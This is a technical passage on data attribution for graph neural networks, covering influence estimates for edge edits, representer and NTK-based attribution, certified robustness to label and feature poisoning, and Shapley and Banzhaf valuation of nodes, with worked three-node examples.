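The parameter shift is the effect of learning different parameters after an edge edit, with messages still taking their old paths. The propagation change is the effect of the new paths, with the parameters fixed. The edit also has a joint effect, because the new parameters act on the new representations. A first-order split omits this joint effect, which is reasonable if both changes are small.

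### The response function for an edge edit

For the parameter shift, Heo and colleagues adapt the proximal Bregman response function, which describes a trained model that adjusts to an edit while changing as little else as possible. Let $o_v(\theta, \mathcal{G})$ be the network's output at node $v$, $L_v(\theta, \mathcal{G})$ the loss there, $\mathcal{G}'$ the edited graph and $\theta^s$ the parameters where training stopped. The edge version minimises

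$$\frac1N \sum_{v} D_v\big(o_v(\theta, \mathcal{G}),\, o_v(\theta^s, \mathcal{G})\big) + \epsilon \sum_{v} \big[ L_v(\theta, \mathcal{G}') - L_v(\theta, \mathcal{G}) \big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2 ,$$

where the sums run over the $N$ training nodes. In place of one removed example's loss, the middle term has the same swap of losses as the SGC formula, which is complete at $\epsilon = 1/N$. The other two terms are those of the original version, with the outputs computed on the old graph.

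Estimating the response requires the curvature of this objective at $\theta^s$. In a nonlinear network, the second derivative of one node's loss has two parts:

$$\nabla^2_\theta L_v = J_v^\top H_v J_v + \sum_k \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial o_{v,k}} \nabla^2_\theta\, o_{v,k} .$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix approximates the Hessian of the training loss by averaging $J_v^\top H_v J_v$ over the training nodes. Here $J_v$ holds the derivatives of the outputs at node $v$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_v$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The part of the Hessian that this approximation drops can have negative eigenvalues, but it is zero for SGC because SGC's outputs are linear in the parameters.

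A network with two weights in a row shows the difference between the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix. The network outputs $w_1 w_2$, the label is 1, and training on squared error stopped with both weights at 0.5. The Hessian then has eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25, so its inverse would reverse the estimated response in one direction. The Gauss–Newton matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, and adding any positive damping $\lambda$ makes it invertible.

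The damped Gauss–Newton matrix only approximates the Hessian of the training loss, but it is the exact curvature of the response function at $\theta^s$. The divergence $D_v$ has zero slope there, so the part of the curvature that contains first derivatives of the loss disappears. The curvature matrix and the response function should therefore be chosen together. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* notes that networks with a singular Hessian have no unique ordinary response to estimate.

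Writing $M$ for the Gauss–Newton matrix, the complete estimate is

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac1N \nabla_\theta f^\top (M + \lambda I)^{-1} \sum_v \big[ \nabla L_v(\theta^s, \mathcal{G}') - \nabla L_v(\theta^s, \mathcal{G}) \big] \;\pm\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial a},$$

with a minus sign before the last term for a deletion and a plus sign for an insertion. (Two lines of the derivation in the appendix of Heo and colleagues lose a minus sign, but the final formula has the right one.)

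Inserting an edge uses the same calculation in the other direction. An absent edge has weight 0, $\mathcal{G}'$ is the graph with the edge added, and $\partial f / \partial a$ measures how $f$ starts to change as the weight rises from 0. Earlier influence methods for graphs considered only deletions, although swapping the losses would work for insertions too. *Harnessing Influence Function in Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, by Jung, Kim and colleagues, proposes HINT-G, which aims to improve explanations by also considering absent edges.

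Inserting an edge adds a path but also reduces the weight of existing neighbours, as *Pair-Centric Graph Rewiring for Over-Squashing via Optimal Transport-Guided Communication Alignment* (2026) shows for random walks. A new edge makes it easier for information to travel between two nodes only if the walks it adds outweigh the ones it dilutes. In the three-node example, adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 would lower node 2's weight in node 1's average from 1/2 to 1/3.

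### Both edges of the three-node example

The trained parameter is $\theta = 1/6$, the curvature is 6 and $f(2) = 1/3$. Deleting edge 1–2 leaves node 1 with only its own feature, so $z_1$ rises from 2 to 4. Node 1's loss gradient was $2(\frac26 - 1) = -\frac43$ and is now $4(\frac46 - 1) = -\frac43$. The two happen to be equal, so retraining leaves $\theta$ at 1/6. Node 2 now averages only its own feature and node 3's, so $z_2$ falls from 2 to 1 and $f(2)$ falls to 1/6, a change of −1/6 that comes entirely from propagation.

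Deleting edge 2–3 has the opposite result. Node 2 now averages 4 and 0, so $z_2$ stays at 2. Node 3 keeps only its own feature, so $z_3$ rises from 1 to 2. Nodes 1 and 3 then have equal representations and opposite labels, and retraining gives $\theta = 0$. The prediction falls to 0, and the whole change of −1/3 comes from the parameter shift.

| Edit | New $\theta$ | New $z_2$ | Actual change in $f(2)$ | Estimated parameter shift | Estimated propagation change |
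|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 1–2 | 1/6 | 1 | −1/6 | 0 | −1/9 |
| Delete 2–3 | 0 | 2 | −1/3 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Insert 1–3 | 0 | 2 | −1/3 | −1/2 | 0 |

A method that estimates only the parameter shift would assign edge 1–2 no influence on node 2, even though deleting the edge halves the prediction. A method that keeps the parameters fixed would also wrongly assign no influence to edge 2–3.

The combined estimates assign each effect to the correct part but get its size wrong. For edge 1–2, the average is $z_2 = (4a + 2)/(a + 2)$. Its slope is 2/3 at $a = 1$ and rises to 3/2 at $a = 0$, so extrapolating from $a = 1$ gives a fall in $z_2$ of 2/3, when the actual fall is 1. For edge 2–3, node 3's gradient rises from 7/6 to 8/3, and dividing the difference by the original curvature of 6 gives $\Delta\theta = -1/4$. The larger $z_3$ raises the curvature to 9, and dividing by 9 instead gives the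 exact answer, −1/6.

The formula computes the training losses on the fully edited graph but estimates the propagation change from a slope. Using a slope for both would be worse here, because the estimated parameter shift for edge 1–2 would be +1/9 and the total would be zero. Computing both on the edited graph would be better. One run of the trained network on $\mathcal{G}'$ gives the exact propagation change, $f(\theta^s, \mathcal{G}') - f(\theta^s, \mathcal{G}) = -1/6$. The slope is faster, since one backward pass gives the derivatives for all edges at once.

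### Experiments

Heo and colleagues compared estimated and actual influence on validation loss, over-squashing and Dirichlet energy. Over-squashing occurs when distant nodes' features barely affect a node's representation. Dirichlet energy, in its simplest form, is the sum of squared differences between the representations of linked nodes. When it is very low, neighbouring nodes have become almost indistinguishable, a problem called over-smoothing.

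Both properties depend directly on the graph, so an estimate of the parameter shift alone should predict them badly. In the three-node example, the Dirichlet energy of the predictions is $(\frac13 - \frac13)^2 + (\frac13 - \frac16)^2 = \frac1{36}$. Deleting edge 1–2 reduces it to zero without any change in $\theta$.

The experiments support this. Heo and colleagues' method achieved a correlation of up to 0.95 between estimated and actual influence, and 0.84 when 100 edges were added to the graph at once. GIF, a baseline that draws on work by Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, achieved 0.09 on over-squashing and 0.14 on Dirichlet energy.

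Heo and colleagues then used the estimates to rewire graphs. On Cora, edits predicted to lower the validation loss raised test accuracy from 81.0% to 82.1%, while edits that targeted over-squashing or Dirichlet energy did not raise it. Better long-range communication may help little on Cora because its classes depend mostly on nearby documents. The gain from targeting validation loss is about the same as Chen and colleagues' gain on Cora with SGC, and it too may come partly from using validation labels.

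The same estimates can guide an attack, by picking the edits that would harm a model most.

### Each method had its own reference

The correlations for the two methods have different references because Heo and colleagues computed the "actual influence" separately for each method, by retraining with that method's objective. For their own method, the objective was the edge-edit response function. A correlation of 0.95 therefore shows that the linear estimate is close to the full response function, but not that it would predict the result of training a new network on the edited graph.

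The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of method, since the estimates that Bae and colleagues tested were close to the response function but not to the results of retraining. GIF's low scores could therefore come from both its formula, which omits propagation, and its reference, which may be harder to predict. The omission alone would probably keep GIF's scores low on over-squashing and Dirichlet energy, whatever the reference. But the gap between 0.95 and 0.09 does not measure how much the propagation term adds.

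*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026), a paper on explanations, distinguishes two ways of removing an edge while keeping the trained parameters fixed. Structural deletion removes the edge and recomputes the weights of the remaining messages. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero and leaves all other weights unchanged.

In the three-node example, deleting edge 1–2 lowers $z_2$ from 2 to 1, but suppressing its messages lowers $z_2$ to 2/3 because node 2 still divides by three. For edge 2–3, deletion leaves $z_2$ at 2 and suppression lowers it to 4/3. Heo and colleagues' propagation term corresponds to deletion, because the edge's weight also appears in the denominator of the average.

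Di Mauro and colleagues used the same attribution method to rank each trained network's edges twice, once for each kind of removal. They then removed the top-ranked edges in both ways and recorded how much the score of the predicted class fell. The study covered nine graph-classification datasets, networks of two to five layers and ten training seeds. The two kinds of removal are equivalent for GIN, which sums the messages from a node's neighbours without normalising them, and all nine tests confirmed this. For GCN and an attention network, 11 combinations of dataset and model gave reportable results, and in nine of them each ranking produced the larger fall under the kind of removal used to build it.

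So a ranking can do better or worse in a comparison depending on whether the test matches how it was constructed. In the comparison with GIF, however, each method had its own matching test. That avoids penalising GIF for an unsuitable reference, but it makes the two numbers hard to compare.

### What a fair test needs

One remedy is to score every method against both ordinary retraining and the response function. The two nearly agree for a convex model trained to convergence, such as SGC, so a test on such a model could isolate how much the propagation term helps. For nonlinear networks, reporting both scores would show how much of a method's apparent advantage comes from the choice of reference.

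*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) defines a target that isn't tied to any one method. It treats training, including the optimiser and learning-rate schedule, as a function from data weights to a trained model. The target is the output that would result if some of those weights changed. To adapt this to graphs, the weights would have to cover edges, and the final measurement would have to use the edited graph. Retraining is noisy, so each edit would need several random seeds. Another option is to compute the linear datamodeling score, which Kreer and colleagues used, over random subsets of edges instead of examples.

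GIF's updated parameters should also be evaluated on the edited graph, because anyone using GIF to delete an edge would run the updated network on the graph without that edge. For edge 1–2 of the example, GIF leaves $\theta$ at 1/6, and recomputing $z_2$ gives the exact change of −1/6, whereas the propagation slope gives −1/9. For edge 2–3, both methods give −1/2. Without this variant, a comparison can't distinguish the benefit of the new response function from the benefit of using the new graph.

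A fair test should also check the size of the estimates, which correlation ignores. The two deletions in the example have estimates of −1/9 and −1/2 and actual effects of −1/6 and −1/3. The correlation is 1 because there are only two points and the estimates rank them correctly. But $R^2$, which compares the squared errors with those from always predicting the average effect, is −1.2, so the estimates are worse than that constant prediction. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, report $R^2$ beside rank correlation for this reason, and state that their reference is the response function, not retraining.

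The sample of edges also matters. *Lethe* (2026), which tests methods for unlearning edges, scores edges by redundancy and finds that removing more redundant edges raises the training loss less. A random sample from a dense graph may therefore consist mainly of edges with hardly any effect, whose ranking is mostly noise.

### Cost and depth

As with single examples, one can compute the product of the inverse curvature matrix with $\nabla_\theta f$ once and reuse it for all edits. One backward pass gives the propagation slopes. The change in the training gradient, however, requires running the network on each edited graph, or at least on the part near the edge. If $f$ is built from derivatives, as Jacobian measures of over-squashing are, both parts of the estimate need second derivatives.

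There are far more possible insertions than deletions. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of unlinked documents, nearly 700 times its number of links. Differentiating with respect to all absent edges also means storing a full matrix of node pairs, which takes about 1.6 gigabytes for Pubmed at 32 bits per entry. On larger graphs, one would have to choose candidate edges first.

The propagation slope is less reliable in deeper networks because the edge's weight enters the calculation in every layer. With two rounds of averaging in the example, deleting edge 1–2 lowers node 2's representation from 5/3 to 1, a 40% fall. The slope at $a = 1$ is zero, so the linear estimate of the change is also zero. Lowering the weight reduces what node 2 receives directly from node 1, but it also raises node 1's own average and the share that node 2 gives to the other nodes. These effects cancel for a tiny change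 but not for a full deletion. Running the network on the edited graph would again give the exact propagation change.

The effect of depth on the parameter shift is less clear. Basu and colleagues found that greater depth made influence estimates worse. Bae and colleagues separated the sources of error and found no strong relationship with depth, but wider networks had smaller linearisation errors. Neither group tested GNNs, in which an extra layer also enlarges the set of nodes that an edit reaches.

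### Many edits at once

When several edges change together, the errors of the linear estimate can add up. Deleting both edges of the example isolates node 2, whose own feature is 0, so its prediction is 0 for any $\theta$. The actual change is −1/3, but the estimate is $-\frac12 - \frac19 = -\frac{11}{18}$. Much of the error arises because the first-order split omits the joint effect of the changes in $\theta$ and $z_2$. The product of their estimated changes is $(-\frac14)(-\frac23) = +\frac16$, and adding it brings the estimate to −4/9.

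Two 2026 papers from the same group of researchers improve estimates for groups of training examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) expands the quantity of interest to second order in the parameters. This adds a term for each pair of examples, which depends on how well their effects on that quantity align. On six combinations of dataset and model, the new estimates matched the results of retraining without the group much better than sums of individual influences did. When used to choose fine-tuning data for a language model with 8 billion parameters, the method beat earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks, in a setting where ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection.

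Choi and colleagues observe that a sum near zero can hide large effects that cancel. They find that groups whose members' individual influence scores vary more tend to have larger errors. Their correction divides the group into clusters and weights each cluster's contribution separately, using the curvature of the removed examples. For a logistic regression with 30% of its training data removed, rescaling the whole estimate gave a median $R^2$ of 0.891, and weighting two clusters separately raised it to 0.945.

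The same curvature correction would help with edges. For edge 2–3 in the example, it would replace node 3's old curvature of 1 with its new curvature of 4, which raises the total from 6 to 9 and makes the estimate exact. But for a large set of edges, these corrections would involve most of the graph. On the datasets in *Lethe*, removing 1% of the edges affected 58% to 76% of all nodes within two hops, and removing 5% affected more than 85%. At that scale, updating only the affected nodes saves little, and retraining becomes a serious alternative.

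Neither of the 2026 group methods has a published test on graph networks. Both assume that the quantity of interest depends only on the parameters, but an edge edit also changes how messages propagate. Using either method for edge edits would therefore require accounting for the propagation change and its interaction with the parameter shift.

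## Representer-style attribution on graphs

The estimates for node and edge removals describe how a prediction would change after retraining. Representer values instead divide the existing prediction among the labelled nodes. Applying them to a GNN requires no new theory.

### Shares for labelled nodes

Yeh and colleagues' last-layer theorem allows any layers below the last, so these can pass messages. Let $\phi_v$ be the averaged hidden vector of node $v$ that enters a GCN's last layer, and $W$ that layer's weight matrix. If training penalises $\|W\|^2$ and reaches a stationary point, the class scores of a test node $t$ are

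$$W\phi_t = \sum_{i \in V_{\text{train}}} \alpha_i \, \phi_i^\top \phi_t ,$$

where the weight $\alpha_i$ again depends on the model's error on node $i$.

On Cora with its usual training labels, the sum has 140 terms. For graph classification, $\phi$ is a graph's pooled vector and the sum runs over the training graphs.

The decomposition takes a GCN's learned features as given, whereas SGC has no learned features because its last layer is the whole model. Kipf and Welling also penalised only the first layer of their GCN, so the last layer would have to be refitted with a penalty before the training nodes' shares added up to the prediction. Because their network has 16 hidden units, there are at least 124 independent ways to change the 140 training-node weights without affecting any prediction.

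On graphs, the similarity $\phi_i^\top \phi_t$ depends on every feature and edge in the receptive fields of both nodes, but the formula credits only the labelled node $i$. In the three-node example, node 1 has a share of 8/3 and node 3 a share of −7/3, while node 2 and the two edges have none. Yet deleting edge 2–3 and retraining would change the shares to 4 and −4, and deleting edge 1–2 instead would change them to 4/3 and −7/6. Deleting edge 2–3 changes node 1's share without changing $z_1$ or $z_2$, because $\theta$ falls to 0 and the model's error on node 1 grows from 2/3 to 1.

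### Dividing a share among source nodes

In a linear model, each representation is a weighted sum of the original features, so a share splits further:

$$\alpha_i \, z_i^\top z_t = \alpha_i \sum_a \sum_b S_{ia} S_{tb} \, x_a^\top x_b .$$

Here $S$ is the matrix of averaging weights. For several rounds of averaging, $S$ is raised to the number of rounds. Each term corresponds to a pair of source nodes, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ supplies part of the labelled node's representation and $b$ supplies part of the test node's.

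For node 1's share, $z_1 = 2$ comes entirely from node 1's own feature, because node 2's feature is 0. The test node's $z_2 = 2$ consists of 4/3 from node 1 and 2/3 from node 3. The share therefore splits into

$$\tfrac23 \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac43 + \tfrac23 \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac{16}{9} + \tfrac89 = \tfrac83 .$$

The same calculation for node 3's label completes the table:

| | Through node 1's feature in $z_2$ | Through node 2's | Through node 3's | Total |
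|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1's label | 16/9 | 0 | 8/9 | 8/3 |
| Node 3's label | −14/9 | 0 | −7/9 | −7/3 |
| Total | 2/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

A third of node 1's share reaches the test node through node 3's feature, over edge 2–3. Deleting that edge would raise node 1's share from 8/3 to 4, so this third does not predict the effect of deletion. Node 2 still gets no share because the split treats a feature of 0 as no contribution. The split therefore misses dilution, since node 2's 0 halves the averages of both its neighbours.

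A GCN with ReLU units and no bias terms allows a similar split. Doubling all its input features doubles every representation, so each representation equals its Jacobian with respect to the features times the features, and these derivatives can replace the averaging weights. But the features of many nodes together determine which units are active, so the split holds only for the current input.

### The kernel of a very wide network

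In an ordinary GCN, the labels shape both the weights $\alpha_i$ and the hidden vectors that the kernel compares. In an extremely wide network, the kernel is fixed before training starts. The graph NTK compares two nodes by the gradients of their outputs, averaged over random initial parameters:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla f(i)^\top \nabla f(j)\big].$$

As the width grows to infinity, training stops changing this kernel. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, show that this holds for common GNNs with a linear last layer. For a GCN with one hidden layer, the kernel is

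$$Q = S(\Sigma \odot \dot E)S^\top + S E S^\top, \qquad \Sigma = S X X^\top S^\top .$$

$\Sigma$ holds the inner products of the nodes' averaged features. For each pair of nodes, $E$ holds the expected product of their ReLU outputs, and $\dot E$ holds the expected product of their ReLU slopes. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The first term of $Q$ comes from the hidden layer's parameters and the second from the output layer's. Without the ReLU, $E$ equals $\Sigma$ and $\dot E$ is all ones, so each entry of $Q$ is twice the inner product of two nodes' features after two rounds of averaging. For a linear model, the graph NTK is therefore the representer kernel times a constant.

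The link to support vector machines requires a particular loss. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and output weights $W$, training minimises

$$\tfrac12 \|W\|^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i f(i)\big).$$

A node's loss is zero once its prediction has the right sign and a size of at least 1. If training takes very small gradient steps, the prediction at any node $t$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(t)}{ds} = -f(t) + C \sum_{i:\, y_i f(i) < 1} y_i \, Q_{ti},$$

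where $s$ is training time. The penalty pulls every prediction towards zero, and each labelled node with a nonzero loss pushes the prediction towards its own label, in proportion to the kernel. A support vector machine with kernel $Q$ and no offset follows the same equation, so both models end at

$$f(t) = \sum_i y_i \alpha_i \, Q_{ti}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C .$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is 0 for a node with $y_i f(i) > 1$ and $C$ for a node with nonzero loss. It can lie between 0 and $C$ only if $y_i f(i) = 1$. Each prediction is again a weighted sum of similarities, but the kernel now covers all the parameters. Unlabelled nodes and edges still receive no separate attribution, because they affect predictions only through $Q$.

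In the three-node example with kernel $z_i z_j$ and $C = 1$, training gives $\theta = 1/2$ and $f(2) = 1$. Node 1 has a weight of 3/4 and a share of 3. Node 3, which the model misclassifies, has the maximum weight of 1 and a share of −2.

### Guarantees against wrong labels

This form can be used to prove that a prediction would not change if an attacker tampered with the training data. Suppose the attacker can flip one label in the example before training. Flipping node 3's label raises $f(2)$ to 2, but flipping node 1's lowers it to −2, so the prediction for node 2 is not safe against one flip.

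Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, search over all allowed flips without retraining for each one. Their method has three steps:

1. State the attack as two nested problems, in which the attacker chooses labels and training then finds the weights.
2. Replace the training problem with its optimality conditions. The problem is convex, so this loses nothing.
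3. Rewrite the products of labels and weights as linear constraints, which is exact because a label can only be ±1. Two further yes-or-no variables per labelled node record whether its weight is 0, $C$ or in between.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program with three binary variables for each labelled node. A solver searches for the allowed labels that push the prediction furthest towards the other class. If these labels don't change the prediction's sign, no allowed attack can. Otherwise, they are a successful attack.

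A second version looks for the one set of flips that changes the most test predictions at once. Sabanayagam and colleagues applied it to the two largest classes of Cora-ML, a citation network, with ten labelled nodes per class. The table gives the percentage of 50 test predictions that provably stay the same, averaged over five runs:

| Labels flipped, out of 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
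| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| Network without the graph | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 | 17.2 |

Using the graph helps except against the largest attack. The gap between SGC and the GCN is small compared with the variation between runs. Sabanayagam and colleagues can't yet explain why the percentages level off between three and six flips. A few flips may be enough to push nearly every test node into one class, which would leave the nodes already in that class unchanged.

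Guarantees for single nodes are harder to obtain because the attacker can choose different flips for each node. With four flips, none of the GNNs had any guaranteed predictions on this dataset. On the six-class Citeseer network, a GCN with 120 labels was 66% accurate. Only 10.7% of its predictions were both correct and safe against one wrong label, compared with 35.3% for SGC.

Sabanayagam and colleagues consider it infeasible to check every combination of more than one or two label flips. That seems too pessimistic for the two-class experiments. There are only 6,195 ways to flip up to four of 20 labels, and training one small support vector machine for each would cover all the test nodes. The integer program matters more for larger label sets such as Citeseer's, where there are about 57 trillion ways to change six labels.

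### Guarantees against altered features

Altered features change the kernel itself. Gosch and colleagues assume that the attacker can change each feature of certain nodes by at most $\delta$. The features enter the kernel only through the inner products $XX^\top$, and an attack on node $i$ can change its inner product with an untouched node $j$ by at most $\delta\|x_j\|_1$. Applying such limits to the kernel formula gives lower and upper bounds on each entry of $Q$.

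The program then contains products of two continuous unknowns, a weight and a kernel entry, which linear constraints can't represent exactly. Gosch and colleagues let each product take any value that the bounds allow. The solver may therefore combine kernel entries that no real change of features could produce together. Any guarantee it gives is still valid, but failing to get one doesn't mean that an attack exists. In a comparison with actual attacks, the guarantees were close to the best possible for small changes and looser for large ones.

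These experiments also cover the unlabelled nodes that shares leave out. In one setting, the attacker controls only unlabelled nodes, which a neural network without the graph never uses in training. When the attacker controlled a tenth of them in the two-class Cora-ML data, nearly all the GNNs still had more correct, guaranteed predictions than the network without the graph, as long as the changes were small. In a similar two-class graph from Wikipedia, however, control of 2% of the unlabelled nodes could sharply reduce the number of guarantees. Neither method covers changes to edges, which Gosch and colleagues describe as an open problem.

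### From infinite to finite width

All results in both papers are for infinitely wide networks. For a finite network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the output differs from that of the support vector machine by at most a constant times $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. The value of $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$ is 0.69 for the 16 units of Kipf and Welling's GCN, 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million.

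The constant is unknown. Sabanayagam and colleagues give a faster rate, $\ln w / w$, in an appendix, but note that no one can compute the bound for a particular network until the constants are known. A guarantee carries over only if the worst-case prediction is further from zero than this unknown gap, so the results don't yet certify any specific finite GNN.

The fixed kernel may also describe ordinary networks poorly, because they learn features as they train. In Tsai and colleagues' deletion tests on CIFAR-10, an NTK computed from the untrained network did much worse than one computed at the end of training. These tests used small image networks, but a GCN with a few dozen hidden units is also far from the infinite-width limit.

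### Similar graphs and typical nodes

Another approach is to build the classifier from similar training examples, so that the shares are part of its definition. Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, train a GIN to classify molecules and then discard its last layer. For each test graph, they find the 50 training graphs with the nearest representations and approximate the test graph's kernel features by a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights:

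$$\min_{\theta \ge 0} \Big\| \phi(x) - \sum_i \theta_i \, \phi(x_i) \Big\|^2 .$$

The weights are scaled to add up to 1, and the probability of each class is the total weight of the training graphs in that class. A training graph with a scaled weight of 0.3 therefore contributes exactly 0.3 to the probability of its own class.

Most of the 50 weights are zero because the method drops redundant neighbours. If two candidates have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, both keep a positive weight only when the ratio of their similarities to the test graph is between 0.9 and 1.11. Otherwise, the closer one gets all the weight. Since a graph's weight depends on which other graphs are nearby, the method does not have the form of a generalized representer. For the three nodes with a Gaussian kernel, node 1 would get all the weight because its representation is identical to node 2's, and the explanation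 would leave out node 3's opposing label.

On NCI1, the only dataset tested, the new classifier beat the original last layer at the best checkpoint, for example with 82.7% accuracy against 77.9% at epoch 90. With the final parameters, it generally did worse. The weights explain the new classifier, not the GIN it replaces. Bolević and colleagues did not test whether removing the highly weighted graphs and retraining would change the predictions.

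*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains a whole class instead of one prediction. It finds typical nodes, called exemplars, in the space of node representations. A node is a good candidate if it is among the nearest neighbours of many other nodes with the same predicted class. A greedy search repeatedly adds the exemplar that covers the most uncovered nodes, and is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. For each exemplar, a language model then writes a short program that separates the nodes around it from other nodes. The model improves the program over several rounds and translates it into plain language. Participants in a 60-person study preferred these texts to drawings of subgraphs.

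Exemplars summarise how the trained network groups nodes. The selection uses predicted classes, not training labels, so a node can be an exemplar even if its label hardly affected training. The method therefore does not show which labels caused a prediction.

### Edges as training examples

In some problems the training examples are themselves edges, so edges do receive shares. In a recommender system, for instance, users and items are nodes and ratings are edges. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* covers models that predict the full table of ratings under a penalty favouring simple, low-rank tables. It divides a predicted rating among other users' ratings of the same item, weighted by how similar the users are, and separately among the same user's ratings of other items, weighted by how similar the items are. Each set of shares adds up to the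 full prediction, so the paper's combined list adds up to twice the prediction, which doesn't affect how the ratings are ranked.

In a test on Amazon reviews of video games, the experimenters deleted the 3 to 15 ratings with the highest representer scores and retrained a standard factorisation model. The predicted rating fell by an average of 0.184 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.123 when they selected ratings using a fast version of influence functions and 0.070 when they selected them at random. The scores are only approximate for this model because it has no low-rank penalty, but they still helped to find influential ratings.

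Knowledge graphs store facts as labelled edges, such as "wheel, part of, car". In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) tested whether comparing features finds influential facts as well as comparing gradients does. They took 100 test facts that a model had ranked first, deleted one neighbouring training fact for each, chosen by the method being tested, and retrained the model. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the test facts after retraining on WN18RR, a graph of word meanings. The value was 1 before the deletions, and a lower value afterwards means the method chose more influential facts.

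| How the deleted fact was chosen | DistMult | ComplEx | TransE | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Inner product of features | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Cosine of features | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

For the three shallow models, cosine similarity between features worked at least as well as gradients and influence functions, but it failed on ConvE, which has convolutional layers. The plain inner product was barely better than chance on any model, probably because facts whose feature vectors have large norms dominate the ranking. Representer values multiply this same inner product by a weight, which this test left out.

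On FB15k-237, a denser graph, the methods differed much less. Even deleting a random fact from anywhere in the graph lowered the score to between 0.63 and 0.75. Much of that fall probably comes from retraining itself, since the test included only facts that the first model had ranked perfectly.

### What the methods cost

Here $m$ is the number of labelled nodes. The times come from the experiments above.

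| Method | Preparation | Each explanation or guarantee | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer representer values | One run of the network for all nodes; refit the last layer if necessary | $m$ inner products | Trained network, graph and labels |
| Support vector machine with the graph NTK | Kernel matrix and one convex problem with $m$ unknowns | $m$ kernel values | Architecture, graph and labels |
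| Guarantee against wrong labels | Kernel matrix | Seconds to minutes per node with two classes; 4.2 hours on average for 50 nodes together | The same |
| Guarantee against altered features | Bounds on the kernel matrix | Up to about a minute per node with two classes; up to 10 hours with seven | The same |
| Non-negative kernel regression | Representations of all training graphs | Neighbour search and a problem with 50 unknowns | Trained network and training graphs |
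| Exemplars | Neighbour search for a sample of nodes, then repeated calls to a language model | One rule per exemplar | Trained network and graph |

Training the support vector machine requires only the $m^2$ kernel values between the $m$ labelled nodes, and each test node adds $m$ more. For Cora's 140 labelled nodes, training requires 19,600 values. But the kernel formula uses matrices that cover all pairs of nodes, each with 7.3 million entries for Cora and 389 million for Pubmed. With one hidden layer, each kernel value depends only on pairs drawn from the two nodes' immediate neighbourhoods, so a sparse graph doesn't require the full matrices. In deeper networks, this saving disappears because the neighbourhoods soon cover most of the graph.

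Basic exemplar selection also compares all pairs of nodes. Armgaan and colleagues avoid this by searching for the neighbours of only a random sample of nodes. About 3,000 sampled nodes are enough to estimate, to within 0.05 and with 95% confidence, the fraction of nodes that a candidate covers, however large the graph is.

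## Valuing nodes by their average contribution across subsets

Influence functions on graphs, and the retraining they approximate, compare the full graph with a graph that lacks one item. Two nodes that carry the same information can then both look worthless, because removing one leaves the other in place. The alternative is to add a node to many subsets of the data and average the resulting changes.

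### Two duplicate nodes

Suppose a classifier is 50% accurate without nodes A and B and 90% accurate with either or both. Removing either node alone doesn't change the accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. Leave-one-out, which removes each node in turn and retrains, therefore gives both nodes a value of zero.

Let the utility $u(S)$ be the performance of a model trained only on the subset $S$, usually its accuracy on held-out nodes. The marginal contribution of node $i$ to $S$ is $u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)$. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages this contribution over every order in which the $n$ nodes could be added. Suppose there are two nodes, and whichever is added first contributes 40 points while the other contributes nothing. Each node's value is then 20 points.

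The Banzhaf value averages over subsets instead of orders. With both sums running over all subsets $S$ that exclude $i$, the two values are

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}} = \frac1n \sum_{S} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big], \qquad \phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S} \big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so most of its weight falls on subsets with about half the nodes. The two values are the same for A and B but differ greatly for ten copies of a node. Each copy has a Shapley value of 4 points but a Banzhaf value of only 0.08, because a copy adds to the gain only when the other nine are absent, and just one of the 512 subsets of those nine is empty. A weighted Banzhaf value avoids this by including each of the other nodes with a probability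 $\alpha$ below 1/2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the other nine copies are all absent 39% of the time, and each copy's value is 15.5 points. Only the Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the total gain.

Neither value distinguishes redundant nodes from unrelated ones. Two unrelated nodes that each add 20 points would get the same values as A and B, although removing one of them would lose 20 points instead of none. The zero from leave-one-out is the right value for deciding whether to remove only A or only B.

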